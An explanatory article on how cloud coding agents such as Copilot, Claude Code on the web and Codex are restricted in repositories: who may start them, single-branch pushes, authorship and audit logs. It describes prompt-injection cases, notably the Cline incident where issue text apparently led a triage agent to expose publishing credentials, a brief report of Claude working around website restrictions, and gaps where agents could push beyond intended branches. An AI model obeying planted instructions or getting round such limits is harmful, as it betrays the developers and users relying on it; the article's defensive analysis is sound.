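# Built-in repository permission limits on cloud coding agents

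## How an agent's change reaches a codebase, and what a built-in limit is

A cloud coding agent is an AI system that works on a programming task on a remote machine, without step-by-step supervision, and returns a proposed change to the code. The main products are GitHub Copilot cloud agent, Anthropic's Claude Code on the web, OpenAI Codex and Google's Jules. The companies that make these agents restrict who may start one, where in the code it may write, and what must happen before its work is accepted. A built-in limit is a restriction that applies regardless of the prompt and the model's response to it. GitHub has documented its built-in limits most fully.

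By April 2026, GitHub had renamed Copilot coding agent to Copilot cloud agent, and its usage reports included both names (*Copilot cloud agent fields added to usage metrics*, 2026). Some GitHub pages still use the old name for the same agent. Copilot's "agent mode" is a different feature that runs in a programmer's editor and changes files on the programmer's own computer.

### One task, from issue to merge

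Suppose an online shop prints the dates on its invoices in the American order, and its British customers complain. The shop keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, a store of files with a record of every change to them. Someone opens an issue, an entry in the repository's list of bugs and requests, describing the problem. A developer then gives the task to the agent, Copilot, by picking it from the list of people who can take the issue on. That developer is called the requester. The limit on who may start the agent applies at this step. As of July 2026, GitHub let people choose a repository for Copilot only if they had write access to it, meaning permission to push (send) code there.

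The model receives the issue's title and description, the existing comments, and any extra instructions from the requester. It does not receive comments added to the issue later. If a colleague remembers an hour later that the German invoices should stay as they are, they have to say so on Copilot's pull request.

GitHub starts a temporary machine for the session, where the agent can read and edit the code and run the tests. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* (undated) gives a maximum session length of 59 minutes, which no setting can extend. An agent fetches code and sends changes back using an access token, a credential that lets software act on a repository within set permissions. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the token for its coding agent carries either the user's own permissions or those of Mistral's app, whichever are narrower. GitHub (2025)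 wrote in a blog post on its security principles that it revokes Copilot's token once the session ends.

A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository. The shop's accepted code is on the default branch, usually named "main", which the agent does not edit. For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name begins with "copilot/", and the agent can push only to that branch. It saves its edits there as commits, which are recorded sets of changes, each with an author and a message.

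The next step is the pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a page for review, checks and approval. GitLab, a rival host, calls it a merge request. When a task starts from an issue, Copilot opens a draft pull request and asks the requester for a review when it has finished. A draft is marked unfinished, and nobody can merge it until someone marks it ready for review. In April 2026, GitHub did not let the agent mark it ready. A requester who starts from the agents panel, a task box on GitHub's site, can instead have Copilot work on a branch and decide later whether to open a pull request.

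Most teams test proposed changes automatically. On GitHub, these tests run as workflows, which are automated jobs that start in response to events in the repository. Other workflows deploy the software. By default, workflows on Copilot's pull requests don't run until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

Then people review the change. The shop may have a ruleset, a set of conditions that an administrator puts on branches (branch protection is the older form). One common condition, required approvals, is that a pull request needs a set number of approving reviews before anyone can merge it. The shop can also require approval from code owners, the people or teams it names in a file called CODEOWNERS, for changes to certain files, such as those for billing. A built-in limit also restricts whose approval counts when an agent wrote the change.

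Last, someone merges the pull request, and the new date format becomes part of the accepted code. As of November 2026, GitHub barred the Copilot agent from merging pull requests and from pushing to a default branch. The bar applies to this particular agent, and the final steps are not always left to people alone. In late 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot code review, a separate feature, can approve a pull request.

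Claude Code on the web follows nearly the same path. Anthropic copies the repository to a machine it manages, sets that machine's internet access, and lets Claude work and push a branch. The user reads the changes and creates the pull request. If the user never creates one, the work stays on its branch.

### What makes a limit built in

A built-in limit is a restriction on the agent that the product enforces by default, outside the model, regardless of the prompt. A practical test is whether the forbidden action fails when the model attempts it. For example, if Copilot tries to push the invoice fix straight to the default branch, the push fails even if nobody instructed the model not to do this.

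Written instructions do not pass this test, though they can look like limits. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and a company can distribute its own version to all its staff. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* includes "Never push directly to main" as a sample line for a company-wide file. Anthropic says Claude treats such lines as "context, not enforced configuration". Vague wording and long files make Claude less likely to comply, and if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. If an action must not happen, Anthropic tells customers to use settings that the software enforces or a hook, which is a command that runs before the action and can block it.

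Tool labels can mislead in the same way. Agents often reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and a tool may carry a label such as "read-only". GitHub describes the labels on its own MCP server as advisory and does not enforce them. The permissions of the user's token determine what the server can do for an agent.

A ruleset passes the test, since GitHub enforces it regardless of the model. But the shop has to write the ruleset itself, and it then applies to both Copilot and the human developers. The shop can also exempt Copilot from the ruleset by naming it a "bypass actor". The bar on pushing to the default branch applies only to the agent, and it is there even if the shop's owner has never opened the settings page.

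Built-in limits and customer settings overlap, because customers can switch some built-in limits off. In November 2026, a repository administrator could let workflows run on Copilot's pull requests without anyone's approval. The approval requirement still counts as built in because it applies until someone removes it, but a team that relies on it should check that nobody has. Some customer settings don't apply to this agent. Administrators can use "content exclusions" to make Copilot ignore certain files, but GitHub warns in its overview that Copilot cloud agent will still see those files and can change them.

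Repository limits control what the agent can do to the code. They are also easy to confuse with isolation of the machine, partly because vendors list the two together. GitHub's *Application card*, also undated, lists the single-branch limit among the agent's safety measures, alongside a firewall that blocks connections to unauthorized hosts. The firewall fits the wording of the definition because it is on by default and works outside the model. But it controls the machine's network traffic, and even a well-isolated machine can hold a credential that gives the agent extensive power over the code.

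Claude Code on the web shows that an agent can run in isolation and still have access to many repositories. Anthropic gives each task its own virtual machine, restricts its network access and handles the user's GitHub credentials through a proxy between the machine and GitHub. Yet according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, as it stood in September 2026, a session can access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account. Copilot, by default, can access only the repository of its task. It makes sense to keep the term "built-in limit" for restrictions of this kind, on what the agent may do in a repository, and to treat isolation as a separate protection.

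Where a limit is enforced matters because models don't reliably follow instructions, so they shouldn't be left to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites. The cases the company found had minimal real-world impact.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* for a sibling product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, makes the harsher assumption that an attacker can take over a component and make it "behave arbitrarily within the privileges granted" to it. Under that assumption, an agent's privileges matter and its good intentions hardly do. But enforced limits are blunt. A restriction on branches does not separate good fixes from bad ones, so reviewers must still handle anything that takes judgement.

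### Four dangers

The most ordinary danger is an honest mistake. The invoice fix might pass its tests and still turn 3 April into 4 March on old orders. GitHub's application card warns that the agent's code can look valid but be wrong, or can miss what the developer meant. The repository limits don't improve the code, but they keep the mistake on a side branch, where it is easy to discard. GitHub gives this as its reason for not letting its agents make irreversible changes unless a person is involved. The arrangement is harder to sustain when agents open many pull requests, because someone has to read them all. GitHub's governance guide for large customers lists agents among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organizations.

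Prompt injection is the planting of text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows someone other than its user. In GitHub's 2025 example, an issue contains instructions in invisible Unicode characters. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, sees a harmless bug report and assigns it to Copilot, unknowingly passing on the hidden text. GitHub tries to remove hidden text before the model receives the issue. This doesn't remove visible instructions, such as one halfway down a long file that nobody rereads, so the other limits have to work even when some planted instructions get through.

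The person misusing the agent may also be a colleague. A team that requires one approval wants two people involved in every change. A developer could get around this by having Copilot write the change, so that Copilot appears as its author, and then approving the pull request themselves. This could work even if the model behaves as intended. As of April 2026, GitHub countered this by not letting the requester approve the agent's pull request, according to *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training unit from GitHub's owner, Microsoft.

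Code can also do damage before anyone merges it, because workflows run it. A secret is a stored credential, such as a deployment key, that an administrator can let workflows or agents read. GitHub's agent, Copilot, receives only the secrets that an administrator has set aside for it, not those of GitHub Actions, the company's workflow system. But a workflow that tests the agent's branch may have the deployment key, and it runs the agent's code. One line added to a test file could send the key to an outside server, even though the agent never had access to it. GitHub tells reviewers to be "especially alert" to changes in the folder that holds the workflow files, because those changes alter the workflows themselves.

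### The boundary GitHub defends

GitHub runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, so it has had to decide how much responsibility to take for what the agent does. On its bounty page in November 2026, GitHub asked for evidence that the agent either reached something outside its assigned repository, including a secret or network resource, or landed changes without the review the repository requires.

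GitHub will not pay for a report that the agent read the repository's code or ran its setup steps, because the agent is meant to do both. It also will not pay for a report that an issue's text influenced what the agent did within its own repository, or that the agent proposed insecure code, which a person is supposed to catch in review. Prompt injection qualifies for payment only if it leads to a concrete breach, such as exposing another repository's data or getting past an enforced policy.

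For the shop, GitHub's boundary is the repository itself. If a planted instruction leads Copilot to write a flaw into the invoice code on its own branch, GitHub considers that the responsibility of the shop's reviewers. The boundary's review requirement also depends on the shop's own rules. GitHub treats it as a security flaw if the agent's changes reach a protected branch without the required review, but a branch may not require any. In that case, Copilot still could not push to the default branch or merge its own work there, but a single developer could merge it without reading it.

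## Who may start the agent, and in whose name it acts

Only people with write access can start Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's application card of July 2026 lists this rule under "privilege escalation controls". Privilege escalation means getting a system to do something you have no permission to do yourself. Without the rule, a stranger who can't push code to the shop's repository could ask Copilot to push it for them.

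Suppose the shop has made its invoice code public, so anyone with a GitHub account can open issues and comment on them. A customer comments on the issue about dates, asking for a different tax calculation as well. Copilot's model does not receive the comment because, as of April 2026, GitHub withheld all comments by people without write access. Developers ask Copilot for further changes by mentioning @copilot on its pull request, but a mention by the customer has no effect.

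The rule restricts who can start the agent only as much as the organization restricts write access. A large company may give write access to hundreds of people, and anyone who steals one of their accounts can start the agent too.

Anthropic and OpenAI use the same default in a related kind of product, an "action", which is a ready-made component that runs their agent inside a customer's own GitHub workflows. According to Anthropic's *Security*, a November 2025 page of the action's documentation, only users with write access can trigger it, and bots can't unless the customer allows them. OpenAI's *Security* describes the same write-access default for Codex. Customers can let more people in, though OpenAI advises caution and Anthropic labels the option "RISKY".

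### Hidden text and visible text

GitHub filters out both invisible characters and HTML comments, which are remarks in a page's source that GitHub doesn't display, before passing issues and comments to Copilot. This keeps the text Copilot receives close to what the maintainer read before assigning the issue.

Visible instructions get past both the trigger rule and the filter. Suppose a customer opens an issue about the dates, and the fourth paragraph recommends a date library that the customer wrote. A maintainer skims the issue and assigns it to Copilot. Because the maintainer has write access, Copilot starts, and the model receives the customer's whole description. As of April 2026, GitHub by default checked any library that Copilot added against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, but this check would catch the customer's library only if somebody had already reported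 it.

In its 2025 post on security principles, GitHub asked who gives the order when one person files an issue and another assigns it to the agent. Under the trigger rule, it is the assigner, even though the filer wrote the text. OpenAI raises the same problem with its action. A customer can set up a workflow in which someone with write access starts Codex on a stranger's text, for instance by labeling an issue.

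There is no fix without drawbacks, because bug reports from strangers are a large part of the work a public project might give an agent. Ignoring them would make an agent safer but much less useful. So the maintainer has to read the whole issue before assigning it, and GitHub's bounty rules leave the rest of the checking to whoever reviews the code.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an AI coding agent that programmers install on their own computers. On 21 December 2025 its maker, also called Cline, added a workflow to its GitHub repository that used Anthropic's action to have Claude sort incoming issues. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start Claude by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the workflow's machine. Claude's repository permissions allowed it to read the code and write to issues, but not to push code.

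Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an outsider could use an issue to take control of this workflow and from there reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan went public on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which programmers install packages, and left the exposed one active.

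On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. Cline took about eight hours to replace it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting the blog grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is not malicious, and the rest of the package matched the previous release. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low, but whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

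The link between the issue-sorting workflow and the release is likely but not fully established. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the release to an unknown actor who "reportedly" used prompt injection to get the credentials. Khan had tested the weakness only on a copy of the repository.

The missing limit was the trigger rule, which Anthropic's action applies by default and Cline had turned off. A month before Cline set up the workflow, Anthropic was already describing turning it off as a significant security risk, suitable only for workflows with "extremely limited permissions". Cline may have thought its workflow qualified because it sorted issues and couldn't change code. But shell access let Claude do more than its repository permissions suggested.

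If Cline had kept the rule, the attacker would have needed someone with write access to start Claude on the planted issue. A busy person could still have done that, but the attacker would have had to wait for it, and the person would have had a chance to read the issue first.

### Three arrangements of authority

The code host must determine whose permissions apply to a running agent's actions. If the agent acts through its own bot account, that account's permissions apply, and the user's permissions affect only whether they can start the agent. If it acts as the user, it can do whatever that person's credentials allow. If it acts with shared permissions, an action succeeds only if both the user and the vendor's app have permission for it.

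Suppose a developer can write to the shop's invoices, website and payroll repositories, and the shop has installed the vendor's app on invoices and the website. An agent that acts as the developer can reach all three. With shared permissions, the agent can reach invoices and the website. If a colleague without access to the website starts it, it can reach only invoices. An agent with its own account can reach whatever that account has been granted, which might be invoices alone or everything the shop owns.

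A product can decide whose name goes on an agent's work separately from what the agent is permitted to do. For example, it can limit the agent to shared permissions and still record the user as the author of everything the agent writes.

Copilot acts through its own account, and GitHub records it as the author of each commit and the requester as co-author. In its June 2026 guidance for large customers, GitHub calls the requester the "first-line reviewer" and says that whoever approves the pull request shares responsibility for the merged result. Having a bot as the author creates a problem with approvals, which GitHub needs a separate rule to solve.

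Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code Web, works with shared permissions, but as of May 2026 Mistral recorded the user as the author of both commits and pull requests. The list of authors therefore doesn't show which changes the developer typed and which the agent made, so a company that wants to know has to track this another way. When a company installs the app, it gives the agent access either to selected repositories or to all of them, including any it creates later. One project in Vibe Code Web can span several repositories if they have the same owner.

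Claude Code on the web acts as the user. As of November 2026, Anthropic's default proxy kept the user's GitHub credentials off the agent's machine, which protected them from theft, but GitHub still received the agent's requests as the user's own.

An agent that posts under a user's name can trigger other automation unintentionally. Claude Code has an optional feature called auto-fix, in which Claude watches a pull request, responds to failed tests and review comments, and pushes a fix when it finds a clear one. It may also reply to reviewers under the user's name. These replies are labeled as coming from Claude Code, but other software may ignore the label. Some repositories have automation that deploys infrastructure when someone posts a certain comment, and Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can set it off. It suggests that customers consider turning auto-fix off in such repositories.

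GitLab calls its version of shared permissions "composite identity". GitLab (2025) first offered it to customers in version 17.8, for an integration with Amazon's coding agent, and now includes it in its own agent platform, GitLab Duo. Each agent gets a service account, an account that software uses and no person signs in to. The agent's access token belongs to the service account but also carries the ID of the user who started the agent. GitLab allows a request only if both the service account and the user have access.

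The service account has the Developer role, according to GitLab's *Composite identity* (December 2026). The agent therefore gets only a Developer's permissions, even when someone with the more powerful Maintainer role starts it. But it can work in every project that the user can access and the service account belongs to, even if the user has never run it there. An administrator can access every project, so when an administrator starts the agent, only the service account's memberships limit where it can go. A company that adds the account to all its projects for convenience loses most of the benefit.

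Git, which records changes on both GitHub and GitLab, stores the names of each commit's author, who wrote the change, and its committer, who entered it into the record. According to *Composite Identity*, a November 2026 page for GitLab's own developers, the service account is the author and the human is the committer when an agent pushes commits through Git. The human is also the author of the merge request. GitLab's reason is that compliance frameworks, including those based on the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, typically bar people from approving code they wrote, and GitLab considers prompting an AI system to write code the same as writing it.

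By default, Copilot restricts the agent's access most tightly of the four, confining it to one repository even when the requester has access to everything. Copilot and GitLab Duo both keep the agent distinguishable from the person in the history. Mistral's records make it simpler to identify a responsible person, but they don't show which work the agent did.

### Signatures, session logs and audit records

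Git lets people type any name into a commit's author field, so the name "Copilot" alone is weak evidence that Copilot made the commit. Copilot has signed its commits cryptographically since April 2026, as GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). GitHub marks these commits "Verified", which means the agent made them and nobody has altered them since. Some repositories accept only signed commits, and Copilot couldn't work in those repositories before this change.

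Each commit message links to the log of the session that produced the commit. The log helps explain why the agent made a change, which a signature doesn't show. A reviewer who wonders why Copilot changed tax-related code while fixing dates can follow the link and see what the agent was doing.

Companies with many repositories also need a way to search for agent activity across all of them. They can use GitHub's audit log, a record of events that administrators can send to their own security software. The field `actor_is_agent` marks events caused by an agent, `agent_session_id` links the events of one session, and `user` helps to trace them to a person. If the shop's security team notices that a deployment workflow changed overnight, it can check whether an agent pushed the change, use the session ID to find what else the agent did, and ask the requester about it. GitHub also suggests counting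 sessions per user per day, since an unusual number may mean that someone has taken over an account.

The audit log records that a session began or that an agent pushed commits, but not the steps in between. The team has to combine it with other data from GitHub to see which files changed. The session transcript contains the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and the test results it saw. In June 2026, enterprise administrators could view the last 28 days of sessions, and GitHub said nobody could export the transcripts. By early July, GitHub was offering some enterprise customers a way to receive session data, according to its *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*. The 28-day view matters most for sessions that produced no commits, because they leave no commit message with a link to the session. An agent that only sorts issues, as Cline's did, would produce such sessions.

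From version 19.3, GitLab's audit entries name the service account as acting "on behalf of" the user. GitLab warns investigators to distinguish between several kinds of evidence. The service account's membership of a project shows that the agent could have accessed it, while a session record shows that the agent ran. To find out what the agent read, an investigator needs the records of its requests. One type of audit event covers requests through GitLab's REST API but not cloning a repository with Git. The investigator would have to look for clones in the logs of the job that ran the agent. GitLab also deletes session records after a set period.

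### Automations

Copilot's automations start the agent without anyone having to request each task. GitHub introduced them in June (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Anyone with write access can create one by writing a prompt, choosing the tools Copilot may use, and setting a trigger. The trigger can be a schedule (hourly, daily or weekly), a new issue, or a new or updated pull request. In August, GitHub added a trigger for comments that contain chosen text (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026).

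The write-access rule is weaker for automations. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, as of June 2026, automations ignore events caused by people without write access by default, which GitHub attributes to the risk of prompt injection. But users can opt in to such events. GitHub's leading example of an automation is labelling new issues, which is close to Claude's job at Cline. With the opt-in, the text of an outsider's issue could reach the agent without anyone assigning the issue to it.

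How much harm a planted instruction can cause then depends heavily on the automation's tools. If the automation can only change labels, the instruction can cause little more than a mislabeled issue. If the automation can also push code, the attacker can do more damage, but it still can't act outside its own repository.

Automations also change whose name goes on the work. Copilot is the author when a developer starts it by hand, but when an automation starts it, GitHub attributes the commits and the pull request to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve the pull request. Suppose a developer at the shop sets up an automation that has Copilot try to fix every newly reported bug, and then goes on holiday. If a colleague opens an issue with a badly worded request, Copilot's attempt appears under the absent developer's name, and the developer pays for the session.

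Only the creator of such an automation can see it. The repository's administrators can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt, but not the automation itself, so it can be hard for others to find out in advance that it exists. GitHub stores automations outside the repository's files, so a new one isn't reviewed in a pull request and Git keeps no history of its changes. Both would be possible with a workflow file that did the same job. This is a weakness in an otherwise careful design, because a second person would most want to check the prompt and the choice of tools.

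GitHub offers automations only in private repositories and in internal ones, which are open to members of the company. In June it said that support for public repositories was "coming soon", which suggests that it hadn't ruled this out on principle, but GitHub still excluded them in its access documentation as of 7 September 2026. It doesn't say why. Prompt injection could be the reason, since anyone can open an issue in a public repository, although automations ignore outsiders' events by default.

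GitLab's scheduled automations, by contrast, run with no human user, so composite identity doesn't apply, and the role of a dedicated service account is the only limit on what the agent can do. When no person has made the request, GitLab records the service account as both author and committer. This is more accurate than naming someone who may not have been present when the agent ran, but a company that wants a person to be responsible for every change must appoint one itself.

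## Pushing to one branch only

Once someone with write access has started Copilot, it can write to only one branch of one repository in each session. According to GitHub's application card of July 2026, if a developer mentions @copilot on an existing pull request, Copilot can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it can push only to the new "copilot/" branch that GitHub creates for the task. It can't push to the default branch.

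The limit covers only writing, so Copilot can still read the rest of the repository's code. It applies to each session separately. According to GitHub's overview, Copilot works on one branch at a time and can open exactly one pull request per task, so a developer who hands out ten tasks may end up with ten new branches. Copilot can't change two repositories in one run. If the invoice fix also needs a change to the shop's website, in another repository, the developer has to start a second task there.

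### How it differs from branch protection

The single-branch limit stops the agent from pushing to any branch in the repository except one. It is easy to confuse with branch protection, which can also stop a push to main but covers only the branches that an administrator has chosen.

Suppose the shop's repository has 40 branches and protects only main. A developer with write access can push to the other 39, including branches colleagues are working on. When Copilot is given a new task, it gets its own new branch and can't push to any of the existing 40.

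As of April 2026, GitHub applied both kinds of rule to Copilot, so a strict enough branch rule could stop it from pushing even to its own branch. One example in GitHub's overview is a rule that accepts commits only from certain authors. Making Copilot a bypass actor for such a rule shouldn't give it access to any other branch, because the single-branch limit doesn't depend on the ruleset.

### Where each product checks the branch

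On GitHub, permission to write code normally covers a whole repository. A company can limit an app's access token to certain repositories and kinds of action, but not to one branch. A vendor that wants a single-branch limit therefore has to either put something between the model and the token or rely on whatever branch rules the customer has set up.

GitHub can restrict pushes most easily because it runs both the agent and the site that receives the code. According to its April 2026 account of Copilot's risks, the agent's credentials allow only "simple push operations". The model can't directly run `git push` (the usual command for sending commits) or other Git commands.

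GitHub doesn't define "simple", but the wording suggests that Copilot can make ordinary pushes but not force pushes. An ordinary push adds commits to the end of a branch, and Git rejects it if someone else has added commits in the meantime. A force push replaces what was on the branch and can delete other people's commits.

Anthropic doesn't run GitHub, so it checks the branch in the proxy that handles the user's GitHub credentials. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a push from Claude Code on the web works as follows:

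1. Git on the agent's machine holds a limited credential that Anthropic made for this purpose. It presents the credential to the proxy, along with the commits it wants to send.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the request, including whether the push is going to the branch set for the session.
3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

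Anthropic's undated documentation page *Configure cloud environments* adds that the proxy works separately from the machine's internet setting, so the push check still applies if a customer cuts off a session's internet access.

The proxy also lets requests to GitHub's programming interface (API) reach only the repositories attached to the session, although the user can start a session on any repository their account can see. A session on the invoice code therefore shouldn't be able to use the API to change the payroll code, even if the user could.

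One weakness of this approach is that only the proxy enforces the limit. Because Claude acts as the user, GitHub would accept a push to the wrong branch if the user were allowed to make one. Customers can also run Claude's sessions on their own infrastructure, where, according to Anthropic, the customer's deployment supplies the Git credentials. The branch check may not apply to those sessions.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the sibling product from section 1, doesn't give the agent any write credentials. The customer writes a file that lists what the agent may read and which kinds of write, which GitHub calls "safe outputs", it may request. In version 0.55.0, for example, a customer could give the agent read access to code, issues and pull requests, and permit only one kind of write, pushing to a pull request's branch. The agent edits files and commits them on its own machine. After the agent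 finishes, a separate job with write permission pushes the changes.

An attacker who took over the agent in this design would find nothing on its machine that could write to the repository. They could only submit requests, and only those on the list would be allowed. A customer who wants an agent to sort issues can leave pushing off the list, so that the agent can't write to any branch. As the weakness at Cline showed, though, withholding push permission isn't enough if an attacker can reach other credentials from the agent's machine. The separation also makes the agent less flexible because the push comes after the agent has stopped, so it can't push a fix, wait for the repository's tests to fail and try again in the same run.

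OpenAI relies more on the customer to protect main. According to OpenAI's *Admin Setup*, as of March 2026, Codex uses a short-lived token with as few permissions as possible for each operation, and respects the user's repository permissions and the repository's branch protection rules. This limits the damage from a stolen token, which soon expires and can't push code if it was made only for reading. But a token that can push the invoice fix to a side branch also has enough permission to push to main, unless a rule on main forbids it. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe a separate check on which branch Codex pushes to.

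Another Codex default partly makes up for this. Its cloud agents have no internet access while they work, so a running agent has no obvious way to push anything to GitHub. Another version of OpenAI's *Admin Setup*, undated, describes users with repository access pushing pull requests from their finished tasks. So it seems that the agent ordinarily produces the change and a person decides to send it.

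Cursor, which makes a code editor, also has cloud agents that work on GitHub repositories. In *Cursor Cloud GitHub Auth Broken After Token Expiration*, a bug report on the company's forum, a user describes trying to push after merging a feature branch into master, an older name for the main branch. Pushes failed until the user removed an expired GitHub token from the Git settings of the agent's workspace.

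One bug report suggests that Cursor put a working credential where the agent's code runs, which Anthropic designed its proxy to avoid. The report can't establish which branches Cursor's agents may write to, since something outside the workspace might still have rejected the push.

A team considering Cursor, Google's Jules or Cognition's Devin can test whether the agent is limited to one branch. It could create an empty repository with no branch rules, give the agent a task there, and then ask it to push a harmless change to main. If the push goes through, there is no limit. If the agent declines, the test is inconclusive, because the refusal may come from the model rather than from a permission limit. Someone would then have to run the push command by hand on the agent's machine, if the product allows it.

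### How GitHub loosened the limit

GitHub launched its agent in May 2025 with a stricter rule. As of June 2025, Copilot could push only to branches whose names began with "copilot/". It also couldn't work on pull requests it hadn't created, and it always started from the code on the default branch, according to GitHub's June 2025 page on assigning tasks. An independent guide, *GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*, cites GitHub's blog for the reason, which was to protect the default branch and a team's existing branches.

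This simple rule let anyone tell from a branch's name whether Copilot might have written to it. It also barred Copilot from pushing to main, since "main" doesn't begin with "copilot/".

It also made Copilot hard to use on work already under way. In *Feature Limitation*, a 2025 discussion on GitHub's forum, one user had created a branch for an issue before assigning the issue to Copilot, which ignored the branch. The user called this "a showstopper for most issues". The complaint was about which code Copilot started from, not where it could push, but a developer who wanted help with a half-finished branch ran into both restrictions.

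In October 2025, GitHub began to let developers mention @copilot on a pull request that a person had created. Copilot opened a second pull request "on top of" the first, to be merged into that person's branch instead of main. It didn't change that branch directly.

Suppose a developer at the shop has written the date fix herself, and one test fails. She mentions @copilot to ask for a repair. Copilot puts the repair on its own branch and opens a pull request to merge it into hers. She can merge that pull request, or close it and leave her branch unchanged. GitHub's stated reason for this arrangement was that the developer kept control of the original pull request.

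In March 2026, GitHub relaxed the push limit itself. *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* says that when someone mentions @copilot, Copilot now pushes its commits directly to the existing pull request's branch. The announcement lists uses, such as fixing failed tests and responding to review comments, but doesn't give a reason for the change. The most likely reason is convenience, because under the October arrangement a one-line test fix needed its own pull request, which someone had to read and merge before the original could move forward.

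GitHub has since added a "Fix with Copilot" button to pull requests with merge conflicts, which arise when two people change the same lines. A developer can now click the button to have Copilot resolve the conflict, which brings the agent onto the branch without a written comment.

The March change gives the person who mentions @copilot little new power, because that person needs write access and could usually push to the same branch anyway. But it does remove a checkpoint. Before March, a person had to accept Copilot's commits before they joined a human's branch, and now the commits are already there when Copilot requests a review. The team can still reject them before they reach main, but someone has to remove them from a branch that also contains good work.

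Developers can still ask for the October arrangement by writing something like "open a PR to fix the tests". This is an instruction to the model, so it isn't a built-in limit by the test in section 1. Copilot can write to the pull request's branch as soon as someone mentions Copilot in the pull request, so the single-branch limit won't stop it if it misreads the comment and pushes directly.

When GitHub announced the March change, Copilot still couldn't work on pull requests from forks. A fork is a contributor's own copy of the repository, and people without write access usually contribute through one. This limit fits the rule that Copilot can write only to the repository of its task, since a fork is a different repository.

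At the end of the same month, GitHub stopped requiring a pull request for every task (*Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Copilot could still push to only one branch, but its work became less visible. A colleague who follows the shop's pull requests won't see a branch that Copilot is changing without one.

Some published descriptions are out of date. Microsoft's training unit on Copilot's risks still contains the 2025 rule that the agent can push only to "copilot/" branches. An administrator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that Copilot never pushes to a developer's own branch.

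The product has changed again since GitHub last stated the full limit in July. GitHub (2026) announced in August that it would merge the cloud agent with Copilot Chat, its question-and-answer assistant, no earlier than 28 September, and that the agent would run in a new, faster kind of sandbox. In November, GitHub's guide for large customers still said Copilot couldn't push to a default branch, but didn't mention the restriction to a single branch. GitHub has given no sign of dropping that restriction, but a company that depends on it should test it in the new version.

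### Hard cases

The limit is most useful when unfinished code on a side branch can't do any harm, but in some repositories it can. Suppose the shop's hosting company puts every pushed branch online as a preview that uses the real order database. Copilot pushes its first attempt at the date fix to its own branch. Within minutes, a preview is running that code and writing wrong dates into real orders, even though the limit has kept the code off the main website.

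GitHub's approval rule for workflows (section 4) doesn't control a service that builds the code on its own servers. The shop could tell the service to skip branches whose names begin with "copilot/". In 2025 this would have excluded all of Copilot's pushes, but since March 2026 Copilot has also added commits to developers' own branches, which this wouldn't exclude.

The better fix is to restrict what a deployment can reach. If the shop deploys through GitHub, it can use environments, which are named deployment targets with their own rules. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, environments can be used to require approval before a job continues, restrict access to secrets, and control where code can go. The shop could let any branch produce a preview with invented orders but keep the password for the real database in an environment that only main can use.

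A long-lived branch can cause the same trouble. Many teams run a branch called "staging" on a test site and release new versions by opening a pull request from staging into main. If someone mentions @copilot on that pull request, Copilot can push directly to staging, because that is the pull request's branch. Everyone who uses the test site then gets Copilot's changes immediately. GitHub's description of the limit doesn't distinguish a branch like this from one developer's private work, so the shop would have to protect staging with its own rule.

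Limiting Copilot to one branch for a session doesn't protect other people working on that branch. Suppose two developers, Amir and Beth, share the branch for a new invoice layout. Amir mentions @copilot on their pull request and asks it to tidy up the tests. Copilot pushes three commits while Beth is still writing code on her own computer. An ordinary push from Copilot doesn't destroy her work, but Git will reject her next push until she combines her code with Copilot's. She may then be building on code that neither she nor Amir has read. Amir could have asked for a separate pull request, which is probably the better habit on a shared branch.

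Beth could lose more with Claude Code on the web. Its auto-fix feature works on any existing pull request whose address the user pastes into a session. Anthropic tells users to resolve merge conflicts by asking Claude to rebase, which rewrites the branch's commits to start from newer code. Git normally accepts a rewritten branch only through a force push. This suggests that Anthropic's proxy checks which branch a push is going to, but not whether it replaces commits already there. If so, the proxy wouldn't stop Claude from overwriting commits Beth pushed after Claude last checked the branch.

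The built-in limit matters most when the default branch has no protection. In a small project that has never set up any rules, everyone with write access can push straight to main, but Copilot still can't. A person has to move its code there, though they might do it carelessly, for instance by merging Copilot's branch on their own computer and pushing the result. GitHub would accept this as the person's own push.

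The same project gets less protection from Codex, because OpenAI's guide refers to the customer's branch rules and the project has none. With Claude Code on the web, the proxy should reject a push to main unless main is the session's own branch. Anthropic's documentation limits pushes to the "current working branch", which is slightly ambiguous. If it means the branch Claude last switched to, Claude could switch to main and push there. Anthropic's 2025 description, "the configured branch", makes it more likely that the product fixes the branch in advance. Maintainers of a project without branch rules should check whether Claude can push to main this way before relying on the limit.

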